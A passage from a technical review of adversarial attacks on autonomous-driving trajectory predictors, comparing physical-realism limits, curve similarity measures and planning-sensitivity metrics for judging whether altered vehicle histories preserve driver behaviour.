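| Positions, with data-based limits | 3.073 | 0.714 | 0.177 | 49.4 |
| Controls | 1.030 | 0.841 | 0.525 | 1.66 |
| Controls, with the future path also limited | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.054 | 0.90 |

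The mean displacement of 0.525 m is doubtful. The same number appears in the original table as the maximum displacement of another attack, and the attack that differs only in targeting the final error has a mean of 0.267 m.

Judged by distance, the attack on positions looks slightly more faithful than the unrestricted attack on controls. Its maximum displacement is smaller, and its mean displacement is below 20 cm for every goal. But its mean acceleration is more than thirty times as high. Such small displacements are compatible with high acceleration, because alternating errors of 13 cm would be enough to produce 53 m/s² at this sampling rate. The mean curvature of its paths is over 20 per metre, which corresponds to a turning radius of less than 5 cm.

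The data-based limits hardly helped. Schumann and colleagues attribute this mainly to the limits being absolute, which means they restrict the resulting motion but not the change from what the driver originally did. Their own attack limits both, so acceleration may never differ from the recorded value by more than 2 m/s². They also blame the dataset, which includes several collisions with accelerations and curvatures far outside normal driving. These extremes loosen any limit derived from the data. They say this restricts their conclusions about the search attack, and suggest replacing the extremes with a quantile, a value that only a small share of the data exceeds.

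That caveat also applies to their own method, which takes its outer acceleration limits from the lowest and highest values in the same recordings. The tighter limit of 2 m/s² on the change in acceleration does most of the restricting. The study is also limited because every scene is a left turn at a junction, and they recommend using more varied data, such as nuScenes. In the later journal version, Schumann and co-authors extended the tests to two prediction models and several datasets.

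The last row of the table adds a limit on the future path so that the recorded manoeuvre is still within reach. This reduces the maximum displacement of the past path from 84 cm to 15 cm, even though its own cap is still 90 cm. A car moving outwards at the edge of its permitted corridor cannot stay inside it for another second, so it has to begin correcting before the forecast starts. This reduces the shifts in the later part of the observed path, where they would otherwise be largest.

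The results for other goals suggest that the limit itself lowers ADE by less than the drop from 1.030 m to 0.250 m implies. Under the same limit, the attack on the final error produced an ADE of 0.581 m, down from 1.059 m without it. This is more than twice the ADE that the attack aimed at ADE achieved, so that attack had not found the most damaging path available.

A similar problem affects the comparison between types of distance. With the future path limited, ADE fell from 0.250 m to 0.222 m when the car could run early or late along its line, even though this should give the attack more freedom and so raise the error. Schumann and colleagues explain that their combined penalty counts the last observed position twice, and a car that must end near its recorded position has little room to stray earlier. The figures therefore reflect the penalty more than the difference between the two distances.

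### Driving the path again

*SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a different, two-step method to get a driveable path. It first searches for a damaging set of positions within 1 m of the recording, without checking whether a car could follow them. It then simulates a vehicle trying to follow those positions and uses the path the vehicle drives.

The simulated vehicle steers by a method known as pure pursuit. It looks at a point on the desired path some distance ahead, $L$, measures how far that point lies to the side of its current heading, $s$, and aims for a curvature of

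$$\kappa = \frac{2s}{L^2}.$$

It then moves 20 cm along an arc and repeats the calculation. A limit on how quickly the curvature may change represents the limits of a real steering system, and the curvature never jumps from one arc to the next. Yin and colleagues set the look-ahead distance $L$ to two seconds of travel at the scene's average speed. For a point half a metre to the side, a car at 10 m/s has a look-ahead distance of 20 m and a target bend radius of 400 m. At 3 m/s, these fall to 6 m and 36 m. The sideways acceleration, which is speed squared times curvature, is 0.25 m/s² in both cases. The attack is "speed-adaptive" in the sense that one setting gives gentle steering at any speed, which a fixed limit taken from a dataset does not.

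The vehicle steers towards the first position of the recorded future. Yin and colleagues object that AdvDO's paths move gradually away from the original, which leaves an unnatural jump where the altered past meets the recorded future. Steering towards the recorded future removes this jump but guarantees only the next half second of driving.

On 100 scenes from each of nuScenes and Apolloscape, a Chinese urban dataset with the same half-second spacing, the largest acceleration in any SA-Attack path was 1.8 m/s². About 10% of the search attack's paths exceeded 6 m/s², which Yin and colleagues take as the usual maximum for an ordinary car. In the simulator study, the search attack's average acceleration was 49 m/s², and most of the difference comes from the shorter time step. The same zigzag produces 25 times the acceleration at 0.1 s as at 0.5 s, and 49 m/s² divided by 25 is about 2 m/s².

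A path can also have low acceleration without preserving the driver's behaviour. SA-Attack rebuilds the path with a single average speed and then samples the curve at equal intervals. If those intervals are equal lengths of road, a driver who was braking for a junction would appear to continue at constant speed. The altered path would be smoother and easier to drive than the original, but it would lose the braking, which was the clearest sign of the driver's intention.

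### Closeness without physical limits

DTP-Attack, published in March 2026, relies on closeness to the original path during the search and imposes no physical limits. Li and colleagues argue that fixed limits trap an attack in poor solutions and that the right limits differ between a motorway and a junction. They expect closeness alone to keep the altered path plausible.

Li and colleagues report no accelerations or curvatures, so this expectation is hard to check. They do apply a physical test at the end, and an attempt to make the model predict the wrong manoeuvre counts as a success only if the path also satisfies the vehicle model from SA-Attack. The success rates of 41% to 81% therefore include only paths that passed. They do not report how many other paths caused a wrong prediction but failed the physical test. That number would show whether staying close to the original path is enough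 to pass.

Their abstract reports perturbations below 0.45 m for the manoeuvre attacks, but the results table gives perturbation sizes only for the attacks that raise ADE and FDE, where they range from 0.12 to 0.45. The table gives these sizes in metres, although they are mean squared errors and should be in square metres. If the numbers really are squares, 0.45 corresponds to a typical shift of 67 cm. Because the figure is an average over four past positions, it could also result from moving one point by 1.3 m and leaving the other three untouched. That shift would exceed Zhang and colleagues' cap.

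Alternating errors of 45 cm at half-second intervals imply an acceleration of 7.2 m/s², slightly more than an ordinary car can achieve, and errors of 12 cm imply 1.9 m/s². At this spacing, staying close to the original path therefore offers some protection against impossible motion. At ten samples a second, the same 45 cm errors would imply 180 m/s², so the method would need explicit physical limits if applied to denser data.

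The perturbation is also larger when the model under attack is more robust, because the search stops at the nearest path that does enough damage. On nuScenes, it was 0.12 for Trajectron++ without a map and 0.45 with one. A small perturbation may therefore mean that the predictor was fragile, so comparisons of realism between attacks have to use the same predictor and the same damage threshold.

### What fidelity costs in attack strength

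Tighter limits generally weaken attacks. On Apolloscape, Zhang and colleagues raised ADE by 239% with the usual cap of 1 m and by 86% with a cap of 20 cm. The share of attacks that moved the forecast by more than half a lane fell from 53.6% to 27%. In one of their cases, an attack with a cap of 50 cm still moved the forecast 1.27 m to the left on average, and the planning software braked at 12 m/s² in response.

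The trade-off is steeper for some roads and models than for others. In their later work on randomized smoothing, Schumann and colleagues attacked the controls under three caps, using both the simulator turns and drone recordings of German roundabouts. In the roundabout scenes, the attacking car tries to enter in front of a car already on the roundabout. The table shows ADE in metres without a defence. ADAPT is a second prediction model.

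| Recordings and model | No attack | 0.25 m cap | 0.5 m cap | 1 m cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, Trajectron++ | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |
| Simulator, ADAPT | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |
| Roundabouts, Trajectron++ | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
| Roundabouts, ADAPT | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.747 |

For Trajectron++ on the simulator turns, most of the increase in error occurs only when the cap is raised from 0.5 m to 1 m, the range where doubts about the driver's behaviour are also greatest. On the roundabouts, an attack capped at 0.25 m already multiplies the error by more than forty, and relaxing the cap adds little. The same kind of attack barely affects ADAPT there. An error curve over several caps is far more useful than a single result at 1 m, which would not show these differences.

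Physical limits do not always weaken an attack. The stronger variant of AdvDO by Cao and colleagues did more damage than the search attack while keeping within the curvature limit that the search attack broke. Yin and colleagues also obtained larger errors than the search attack with much gentler driving. They think a direct search under constraints gets stuck, and that looking for the damaging shape first avoids this. The sampling interval may also be part of the reason. At half-second steps, an attack can move the recorded positions a good deal and still leave a driveable path, so excluding impossible motion weakens the attack little. At tenth-of-a-second steps, excluding impossible motion rules out most of what an attack on positions does. In the simulator study, the error fell by three quarters when the attack switched from the positions to the controls.

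The roundabout result with a 25 cm cap, the most restrained of these attacks, may not show that the model is fragile, because even a small, drivable change to the path can change the car's behaviour. Suppose a driver is waiting at the entry. In the recording the car stands still for the whole observed period, and in the altered version it creeps forward by 25 cm in the last second. This requires an acceleration of 0.5 m/s², less than a gentle start at a traffic light. A driver who has decided to go would move in the same way, and a model that forecasts the car's entry would be several metres wrong against a recording in which the car kept waiting. Neither the displacement nor the acceleration distinguishes this case from a real failure. Measuring how much of the roundabout error arises in this way would require separating the cars that were waiting from those already moving.

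## Curve similarity measures

Curve similarity measures compare two paths as whole lines, while displacement figures compare them one moment at a time. Comparing whole lines seems closer to comparing what two drivers did. In AdvDO's appendix, Cao and colleagues used five such measures to estimate how much their attacks had changed the driver's behaviour. They took all five from *Similarity measures for identifying material parameters from hysteresis loops using inverse analysis* (Jekel, Venter and colleagues, 2019), a paper about material testing.

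Engineers in that field repeatedly stretch and compress a sample, plot stress against strain to get a loop, and adjust a computer model until it reproduces the loop. The measured and simulated loops may have different numbers of points and no strain values in common, so the engineers cannot simply subtract them. The five measures avoid this problem. The problem did not arise in AdvDO, because an altered path and its original give the car's position at the same moments. The engineers also treat any gap between the loops as an error, whereas a driver can leave the recorded line without behaving differently.

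### Dynamic time warping and Fréchet distance

Dynamic time warping and the discrete Fréchet distance both pair the points of one path with the points of the other. The pairing starts with the first point of each path and ends with the last. Each step moves forward by one point along one path or both, so a point can be paired with several points on the other path. The discrete Fréchet distance is the largest gap between paired points, using the pairing that makes this gap as small as possible. Dynamic time warping adds up all the gaps instead, using the pairing with the smallest total.

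van der Hoog, Klute and colleagues (2024), in *Barking dogs*, give the usual illustration, in which a person walks along one path and a dog along the other. The Fréchet distance is the shortest leash that lets both finish. Time warping adds up the leash lengths at every step.

Trying every pairing would be slow, so both calculations build the answer up from shorter pieces. Let $d(i,j)$ be the distance between point $i$ of the original and point $j$ of the altered path. Let $D(i,j)$ and $F(i,j)$ be the best time-warping and Fréchet scores for the paths up to those points. Then

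$$\begin{aligned}
D(i,j) &= d(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\}\\
F(i,j) &= \max\big\{d(i,j),\ \min\{F(i-1,j),\ F(i,j-1),\ F(i-1,j-1)\}\big\}.
\end{aligned}$$

Both start at 0 in cell $(0,0)$. Every other cell with a zero index is infinite, as *A Gentle Introduction and Tutorial on Deep Generative Models in Transportation Research* (2024) describes for time warping. The score is the value in the last cell.

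A car drives straight at 10 m/s, with recorded positions at x = 0, 5, 10 and 15 m. Variant A shifts every point half a metre to the left, and variant B shifts only the last point.

For A, points with the same number are 0.5 m apart, and points whose numbers differ by one are just over 5 m apart. Time warping starts with $D(1,1)$ = 0.5, and the cells beside it, $D(1,2)$ and $D(2,1)$, are both about 5.52. $D(1,1)$ is the smallest of the three, so $D(2,2)$ = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The next two diagonal cells are 1.5 and 2.0, so the time warping distance for A is 2.0. For B, the first three diagonal cells are zero and the last is 0.5, so the distance is 0.5. The Fréchet distance is 0.5 for both variants, because the largest gap in each is 0.5 m.

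Time warping therefore puts A four times as far from the original as B, while the Fréchet distance is the same for both. A driver would probably judge B to be further from the original, because the car in A goes straight ahead, slightly off-centre, while the car in B has moved half a metre sideways in half a second. That speed, 1 m/s, is well above every sideways speed that researchers use to mark the start of a lane change. If the car continues at that speed, it will reach the middle of the next lane about three seconds later, so it is reasonable for a model to forecast a lane change for B.

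### Area, partial curve mapping and curve length

The other three measures are less common outside engineering. *Quantify the difference between two arbitrary curves in 2D space*, the PyPI page for Jekel's software, describes all three as methods created specifically for identifying material parameters.

The area measure joins each pair of consecutive points on one curve to the corresponding pair on the other, forming four-sided shapes, and adds up their areas. If one curve has fewer points, the algorithm first adds points to it. Where the curves cross, the shape looks like a bow tie, and the algorithm reorders its corners until no sides cross. This reordering can overstate the area between the curves. Suppose a car is 25 cm to the left of the recorded line at one point and 25 cm to the right at the next, 5 m further on. The two triangles between the paths cover 0.625 m², but the reordered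 shape covers 1.25 m². A car that stays 25 cm to the left throughout also gets 1.25 m², so the measure does not distinguish swerving from a steady offset.

Partial curve mapping is meant for curves of unequal length. It slides the shorter curve along the longer one, compares it at each position with a stretch of equal length, and keeps the match with the smallest area between the two. This suits a simulation that reproduces only part of a loop. In driving, however, a car that brakes along the recorded line covers a shorter piece of the same line, so it matches perfectly even though its behaviour has changed.

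The curve length method uses distance along the curve as its only independent variable. It compares points at the same distance along each curve, regardless of when the car reached them.

Jekel and colleagues advise considering several measures whenever a perfect match is impossible. They also found that area and curve length varied more smoothly than partial curve mapping and Fréchet distance as the material parameters changed. This smoothness would matter to an attacker using one of these measures as a penalty, because gradient-based attacks work better on smooth functions.

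### Hausdorff and segment-path distance

Later scenario studies use two measures that do without ordered pairing. For each point of one path, both take the distance to the nearest point of the other path, and then do the same in the opposite direction. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of all these distances. The symmetric segment-path distance averages them within each direction and then averages the two results:

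$$S(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j d(i,j) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i d(i,j)\right),$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of points in the two paths $P$ and $Q$.

Shahbaz (2013), in *Applied Similarity Problems Using Fréchet Distance*, calls the Hausdorff distance too static because it ignores direction and motion along a curve. If a car follows the recorded line in the opposite direction, the Hausdorff distance is zero, and so is the segment-path distance. The five measures in AdvDO's appendix are sensitive to direction. Jekel and colleagues point out that all five give a large value when two curves are identical except that the points of one are in reverse order.

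The two shifted paths score as follows on the measures that are easy to work out by hand.

| Measure | Variant A, all points shifted | Variant B, last point shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete Fréchet distance (m) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hausdorff distance (m) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dynamic time warping (m) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Symmetric segment-path distance (m) | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Area between the paths (m²) | 7.5 | 1.25 |

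None of them puts B further from the original than A.

The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between attacks. In *DeepMF*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generate manoeuvres that make a nearby vehicle collide with the tested car, and score how natural the resulting paths are by segment-path and Hausdorff distance. When the tested car replayed its recorded path, STRIVE, an older method that searches a learned model of traffic for dangerous situations, scored 6.13 on segment-path distance and 94.85 on Hausdorff distance. Zhang and colleagues' attack (ART) scored 23.61 and 38.64. STRIVE is therefore almost four times closer to human paths by segment-path distance but about two and a half times further away by Hausdorff distance. A likely reason is that its paths mostly stay near human ones but sometimes end up far away. In the one scenario that Li and colleagues illustrate for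 all the methods, STRIVE's vehicle leaves the drivable area.

Their own method has the lowest scores on both measures, 1.27 and 11.93, and they conclude that its paths closely resemble those of human drivers. But it produces a collision in 93% of the scenarios. The recorded drivers did not crash, so even the method with the best scores changes their behaviour completely.

### Hesitation disappears in the alignment

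These measures largely discard timing, which often shows a driver's intention. Suppose a recorded driver rolls up to a give-way line and stops, with positions of 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0 m at half-second intervals. In the altered version, the car hesitates before rolling, so its positions are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.0 m. When the forecast starts, the recorded car is standing at the line, while the altered car is crossing it at 1 m/s. At that speed, it will be 6 m into the junction when a six-second forecast ends.

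Time warping matches the recorded car's first position with the altered car's first two, and the recorded car's last two positions with the altered car's last. Every gap is then zero, so the total is zero. The Fréchet, Hausdorff and segment-path distances are zero as well. The area, partial curve mapping and curve length scores are also zero, because both cars cover the same metre of road in the same direction. Comparing the cars' positions at the same moment does detect the change, giving a maximum displacement of half a metre.

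The Fréchet distance ignores speed by design. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces it to the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who in 1906 counted two curves as the same if they pass through the same points in the same order, regardless of speed.

Fast cars are less affected. At 10 m/s and two samples a second, neighbouring positions are 5 m apart, so matching a point to one from a different moment adds far more distance than a shift of a few centimetres. Each point therefore stays matched to the point from the same moment. The Fréchet distance then equals the maximum displacement, and the time warping distance equals the mean displacement multiplied by the number of points. For most traffic, the two best-known curve measures therefore repeat the displacement figures. They add something new mainly when cars are slow, at junctions and crossings, because there they can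 ignore hesitation.

Shahbaz proposes limits on how fast each walker may move along each segment. These could reveal a car that drives much more slowly than the recorded car did on the same stretch. They would not help at the give-way line, because both cars travel at 1 m/s whenever they are moving, and a standstill has no length for a limit to apply to. Van der Hoog and colleagues instead cap how many times in a row a point may be paired. A cap of one removes the alignment altogether. A cap of two already lets the alignment absorb a half-second delay, which is enough for this example.

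Comparing velocities as well as positions works better here. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) defines a trajectory as a series of positions, velocities and accelerations. Suppose each point contains a position and a velocity, and a difference of 1 m/s counts as much as a difference of 1 m. The Fréchet distance between the two cars at the give-way line is then 1.0, because their last points must be paired and their speeds differ by 1 m/s. The distance for variant B rises to about 1.1 while A's stays at 0.5, which ranks them correctly. Including velocity also gives about 2.0 for the car that begins to turn at the junction and about 1.1 for the one that crosses 8% faster, a pair that plain distance ranks wrongly.

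Three hand-made examples do not validate the measure, and weighting metres and metres per second equally is arbitrary. With time warping, A would still score higher than B because A's constant offset counts four times. Calculating velocities or accelerations from positions also magnifies measurement noise.

### AdvDO's scores

Cao and colleagues report the following scores for the similarity between the original and altered histories. Lower means more similar.

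| Measure | search | Opt-init | Opt-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time warping | 0.3558 | 0.2303 | 0.1891 |
| Fréchet | 0.2490 | 0.1429 | 0.0564 |
| Partial curve mapping | 0.0676 | 0.0209 | 0.0210 |
| Area | 0.8892 | 0.5928 | 0.3045 |
| Curve length | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

Both AdvDO variants beat Zhang and colleagues' search attack on all five measures, and Cao and colleagues add that this result agrees with their measure of influence on other road users. Opt-init's result is impressive in that it raised the forecast error far more than the search attack did while moving the car less. AdvDO's advantage on these measures is expected, though, because only AdvDO penalises distance from the original.

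The size of Opt-end's advantage depends heavily on the measure. Opt-end is 1.9 times closer than the search attack by time warping and 4.4 times closer by Fréchet distance. It is also about two and a half times closer than Opt-init by Fréchet distance, but the two are nearly tied on partial curve mapping, at 0.0210 and 0.0209. The curve length scores have only one significant digit, so they give little indication of how large the differences are.

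The ratio of time warping to Fréchet distance roughly indicates the shape of the alterations. It is 4 for variant A, where the shift is spread evenly over four points, and 1 for variant B, where it is all in one. For the attacks it is 1.4 (search), 1.6 (Opt-init) and 3.4 (Opt-end). Opt-init therefore seems to concentrate its shift in a small part of the history. This is consistent with its design, which fixes the car's state at the start and lets the path drift away towards the forecast. Such a path looks more like B, which resembles a lane change, even though Opt-init scores better than the search attack. These are ratios of averages, so they can only suggest a pattern.

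The appendix omits the units, the number of points in each history, the prediction model the attacks targeted, and the spread of the distances. If the distances are in metres, an average Fréchet distance of 0.14 could mean that every path moved about 14 cm, or that nine paths in ten moved 5 cm and the tenth moved a metre. In the second case, one driver in ten may have been behaving differently.

Most importantly, there is no threshold for "same behaviour". Without one, the scores can rank the attacks but cannot show that any of them preserved the driver's behaviour. Scores comparing two unaltered drives by the same person through the same junction would be a natural baseline, but the appendix does not include any.

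### Outliers, sampling rate and k-DTW

Geometry researchers have long known other weaknesses of these measures. For example, a single bad point can determine the Fréchet distance. If twelve positions are each 0.1 m off, the Fréchet distance is 0.1 m, but if one of them is instead 1 m off, the distance rises to 1 m. The time warping distance rises only from 1.2 m to 2.1 m.

In an attack study, a single displaced point is probably the result of the attack, whereas in most geometric work it is a measurement error. The altered path starts out as a copy of the recording, so an error in the recording appears in both paths and cancels out. A measure that gives little weight to a single displaced point may therefore understate the attack.

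Time warping has a different fault in that its distances can violate the triangle inequality, which a proper distance obeys. For example, a waiting car may have twelve identical recorded positions. One altered path moves the car 0.1 m forward at the second position only, and another moves it 0.1 m forward from the second position to the eleventh. Time warping places the first path 0.1 m from the recording and the second 1.0 m from it. The distance between the two altered paths is zero, because all ten forward positions in the second can be matched to the single forward position in the first. The triangle inequality would therefore allow the second path to be at most 0.1 m from the recording.

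*Improved Learning via k-DTW* (Krivošija, Munteanu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise that adds up only the $k$ largest gaps in a pairing and chooses the pairing that makes this sum smallest. With $k$ = 1 it is the Fréchet distance, and with a large enough $k$ it is ordinary time warping. A small $k$ keeps violations of the triangle inequality within a factor of $k$, while a single outlier counts for less than in the Fréchet distance. Krivošija and colleagues report benefits for clustering and classifying curves. But the method doesn't solve the problem with the two shifted paths. With $k$ = 2, variant A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.5, and no choice of $k$ gives B the higher score.

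The time-warping score also depends on the sampling rate. At ten samples a second instead of two, variant A has 16 points, and its score rises from 2.0 to 8.0 although the car has driven the same path. B's score, with the gaps filled in along straight lines, rises from 0.5 to 1.5. Time-warping scores from datasets with different sampling rates are therefore not comparable unless one divides them by the number of pairs.

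The discrete Fréchet distance can be misleading when points fall in different places along the same line. If a car starts slowly and catches up, passing 0, 4, 9 and 15 m, the discrete distance is 1 m, while the continuous distance, which also uses the lines between the points, is zero. The 1 m comes from the coarse sampling, but here it happens to reflect a change in timing that the continuous distance does not measure.

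van der Hoog and colleagues measure how long two paths must stay more than a chosen distance apart, which is useful for finding detours. With a tolerance of 40 cm, variant A is outside it at all four points and B at one. This repair, too, leaves the order unchanged.

### Finding and grouping similar paths

Harder and Behl (2025), in *Trajectory-to-Action Pipeline (TAP)*, tested whether similar curves mean similar behaviour. They took 25,889 nine-second vehicle paths from Waymo's motion dataset and moved them to a common starting point and heading. They labelled each path using rules based on turning rate, speed and acceleration, for example as a gradual left turn followed by driving straight at medium speed. They then found the closest other path to each one, by time warping and by average displacement. The closest path had a different label in 24.1% of cases with time warping and 30.6% with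 average displacement. In one example, both measures matched a path containing a turn to one without it.

These failure rates are probably too high. A match required the same sequence of detailed labels, so a car just above the threshold for medium speed counted as different from one just below it. The labels also don't account for the shape of the road, so following a bend can count as turning. No search could have succeeded for 395 of the paths, because each had a label that no other path shared. The rates also don't apply to attacks, because an altered path is usually much closer to its original than any other driver's path is. Still, time warping did better than average displacement by the same standard, which suggests that some freedom in alignment helps when searching a large collection for roughly similar driving.

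Other tasks place even fewer demands on a measure. Putze and colleagues use time warping and Fréchet distance to check that a set of generated test scenarios is varied. They want large distances between scenarios, and it matters little if two scenarios differ only in position.

In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues group attacks by similarity. Their system, ACERO, searches for manoeuvres that make a self-driving vehicle crash or break a safety rule while the attacking car obeys traffic rules and avoids collisions. In simulation, it found 219 successful attacks on openpilot, a driver-assistance program, and 122 on Autoware, a self-driving system.

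To compare two attacks, ACERO slides the shorter path along the longer one. At each offset it compares the angles of the two paths relative to the victim's starting position, and keeps the smallest difference. Attacks whose difference is below a threshold go into the same group. This reduced the 341 attacks to 28 groups, few enough for four of the researchers to examine the driving logs by hand. They traced 13 groups to blocked vision, ten to perception errors and five to planning errors. In one case the attacker feinted a lane change in front of Autoware, which then assigned the attacker's predicted path to a stationary police car and drove into the car.

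Song and colleagues had to set different grouping thresholds for different driving tasks, because motorway paths are on a larger scale than city-street paths. The printed algorithm also adds up signed differences, so deviations in opposite directions can cancel out. These flaws are tolerable when sorting attacks, since a researcher who groups an attack wrongly loses some time and can find the mistake in the logs. They matter more in a robustness test, where a path wrongly accepted as unchanged behaviour would count as a failure of the prediction model.

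## Influence on other road users as a measure

The distance and curve measures do not account for other road users. In AdvDO, Cao and colleagues based their main proxy for behaviour change on the car's influence on those road users. The idea is that if the altered car affects its neighbours' driving about as much as the recorded car did, its driver is probably still doing the same thing. The underlying quantity, planning sensitivity, comes from *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021), which has a different purpose, to judge forecasts by their consequences.

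### A cost learned from driving

Ivanovic and Pavone give the example of a human driver who is about to turn right next to a self-driving car. Two forecasts of the human's path are equally far from the true one, so ADE and FDE give them the same score. But the first forecast makes the self-driving car take avoiding action, while the second leaves its plan unchanged.

They want a metric that penalises a dangerous error more than a harmless one of the same size. It should reflect the task the forecasts are used for, here planning, without depending on any one planner. It should also need little enough computation to use on large datasets, and people should be able to interpret it.

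The second requirement rules out the obvious approach, which is to run a planner on the forecast and on the true path and compare the two plans. Engineers use many different planners, and a poor score might be the planner's fault. Ivanovic and Pavone work with a cost function instead, a formula that assigns a number to how undesirable a situation is for the driver. Different planners can minimise the same cost. Theirs is a weighted sum of features $\phi_k$ of the traffic situation:

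$$c = \sum_k \theta_k\,\phi_k .$$

The weights $\theta_k$ come from inverse optimal control. Optimal control finds the path that minimises a given cost, and the inverse problem is to find the weights for which the paths people drove minimise the cost. The version used requires only that each path was locally optimal, meaning that no slight change to it would have lowered its cost. The following weights were learned from 128 nuScenes scenes.

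| Feature | Learned weight |
|---|---|
| Squared distance from the lane centre | 1.722 |
| Squared difference between the car's heading and the lane's | 0.562 |
| Squared distance from the goal | 0.000003 |
| Closeness to the nearest road user now | 11.865 |
| Squared control effort | 1.352 |
| Expected closeness to the nearest forecast path | 0.241 |

"Closeness" here is a bell-shaped function, highest when the distance is zero and falling away on all sides.

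The last step is to differentiate the cost with respect to each road user's forecast positions $\hat{s}_a$. The size of this gradient, $g_a = |\partial c/\partial \hat{s}_a|$, is the planning sensitivity. It is large if a small change in the forecast for that road user would change the driver's cost a lot. With $e_a$ for an existing error measure such as ADE, $N$ road users and a weighting function $f$, the planning-informed version is

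$$\text{PI-error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a} f(g_a)\, e_a .$$

Minimising the learned cost reproduced the human drivers' paths fairly well. The largest error in each scene averaged 0.585 m along one axis and 0.661 m along the other, compared with 0.627 m and 0.696 m without the forecast term. The term reduced each error by only about 4 cm, so the recordings probably don't determine the term's weight very precisely, although a forecast's planning sensitivity depends entirely on that weight.

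### Two forecasts with the same error

The paper's numerical example comes from a simpler simulation in which a vehicle has to reach a goal without hitting another vehicle. The cost function has four terms: distance to the goal, control effort, and closeness to the other vehicle now and one step ahead. A navigation program trained by reinforcement learning did the driving, and Ivanovic and Pavone learned the weights from 64 of its runs.

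Another vehicle approaches head-on. Two forecasts of its path both have an ADE of 0.075 and an FDE of 0.15, but one veers into the first vehicle's way and the other steers clear. Their sensitivities are 0.90 and 0.21. The true path has a sensitivity of 0.57. For this example the weighting function is

$$f(g) = 1 + \max(0,\; g - g_{\text{true}}).$$

The forecast that veers in gets a weight of 1 + (0.90 − 0.57) = 1.33. For the one that steers clear, the difference is negative, so its weight stays at 1.00. The weighted ADEs are therefore 0.100 and 0.075, which makes the first 33% higher. Ivanovic and Pavone report 25%, probably because they divided by the larger number, but the ranking is the same either way. The 25% figure also appears in their earlier workshop-length version, *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021), which calls the method a proof of concept.

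More seriously, this weighting adds a penalty only for false alarms. The approaching vehicle was a concern, and the forecast in which it steers clear understates that concern. A car that relied on this forecast might not move out of the way, yet the forecast gets no extra penalty.

### How AdvDO reuses the idea

Cao and colleagues use planning sensitivity in two ways. The first is its original use, weighting forecast errors. For AgentFormer with a map, the weighted ADE rises from 1.38 m without an attack to 2.05 m under Opt-init. The 1.38 m is puzzling because the ordinary ADE is 1.83 m. Every weighting function that Ivanovic and Pavone propose gives weights of at least 1, so the weighted average cannot be lower than the ordinary one over the same road users. AdvDO must use a different weighting or a different set of road users, but the paper doesn't specify which.

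Their second use is the measure of behaviour change. In the original method, one car plans and the sensitivity describes how strongly each other road user affects it. Cao and colleagues reverse the roles in their appendix, so that every neighbour is treated as a planner and the adversarial vehicle is the one exerting influence. For a vehicle with path $X$, they average this influence over the $m$ neighbours within a radius $\rho$ of 5 m:

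$$S(X) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i:\,\lVert X - X_i\rVert < \rho} \text{PI}(X, X_i).$$

They then subtract the value for the original path from the value for the adversarial one:

$$\Delta S = S(X_{\text{adv}}) - S(X_{\text{orig}}).$$

They report these results for AgentFormer with a map:

| Attack | Change in aggregated sensitivity |
|---|---|
| search | 2.33 |
| Opt-init | 1.34 |
| Opt-end | 1.12 |

Both AdvDO variants change the vehicle's influence on other road users less than Zhang and colleagues' search attack does, and Cao and colleagues conclude that the AdvDO attacks are behaviourally more realistic.

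The size of these changes is hard to interpret because they have no units and the paper doesn't give the aggregated sensitivity of the unaltered vehicles. A change of 1.12 would be negligible if that sensitivity is typically 50, but would roughly double it if it is typically 1. The paper also doesn't report the spread across scenes or results for the other prediction models. It leaves out the corrected search attack, which obeys realistic vehicle limits and appears in the paper's other comparisons, so readers can't separate the effect of AdvDO's design from the effect of removing impossible motions.

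The appendix also doesn't specify which cost the measure uses or which positions it differentiates. In the nuScenes cost, closeness to a road user's current position has almost fifty times the weight of closeness to the forecast path. In the simpler simulation, the two weights are nearly equal (0.37 and 0.35). A measure based on current positions could therefore give very different scores from one based on forecast paths.

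### What influence can reveal

The measure is useful because it registers changes in driving that matter to other people. If an attacker delays a driver's braking until the car has passed a pedestrian, a suitable sensitivity measure should register the moving car close to that pedestrian. It can also distinguish a half-metre drift towards a cyclist from the same drift on an empty road, whereas any measure that compares only the two paths gives both drifts the same score.

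Ivanovic and Pavone's examples suggest that planning sensitivity can identify the road users who affect how the car drives. It picks out a group of pedestrians crossing the street, a jaywalker and a merging vehicle, all of which make the car slow down, turn or stop. Ivanovic and Pavone add that distance is a poor substitute because the closest road users are often people on the pavement who have no effect on the car.

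However, planning sensitivity responds to traffic but not directly to the road layout, which often determines what a car's drift means. The nuScenes cost includes the lane only through the planning car's position and heading. These terms don't contain the other vehicle's position, so differentiating the cost with respect to that position removes them. If the adversarial car drifts towards a motorway exit while every neighbour stays at the same relative distance, its influence is the same as if there were no exit.

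The measure is also not fully independent of the attack. AdvDO doesn't optimise sensitivity itself, but it penalises coming close to other vehicles, and sensitivity depends on closeness. The search attack has no such penalty, so the penalty could explain some of AdvDO's advantage even if both attacks preserved the drivers' behaviour equally well.

### Cancellation between neighbours

The average can hide a change of behaviour because a car that moves away from one neighbour often moves towards another. Take a car in the middle lane of three, with a car directly alongside in each of the other two. The lanes are 3.7 m wide, so each neighbour is 3.7 m away. For the closeness function, use a bell curve with a width $\sigma$ of 2 m:

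$$\phi(d) = e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad \left|\frac{d\phi}{dd}\right| = \frac{d}{\sigma^2}\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

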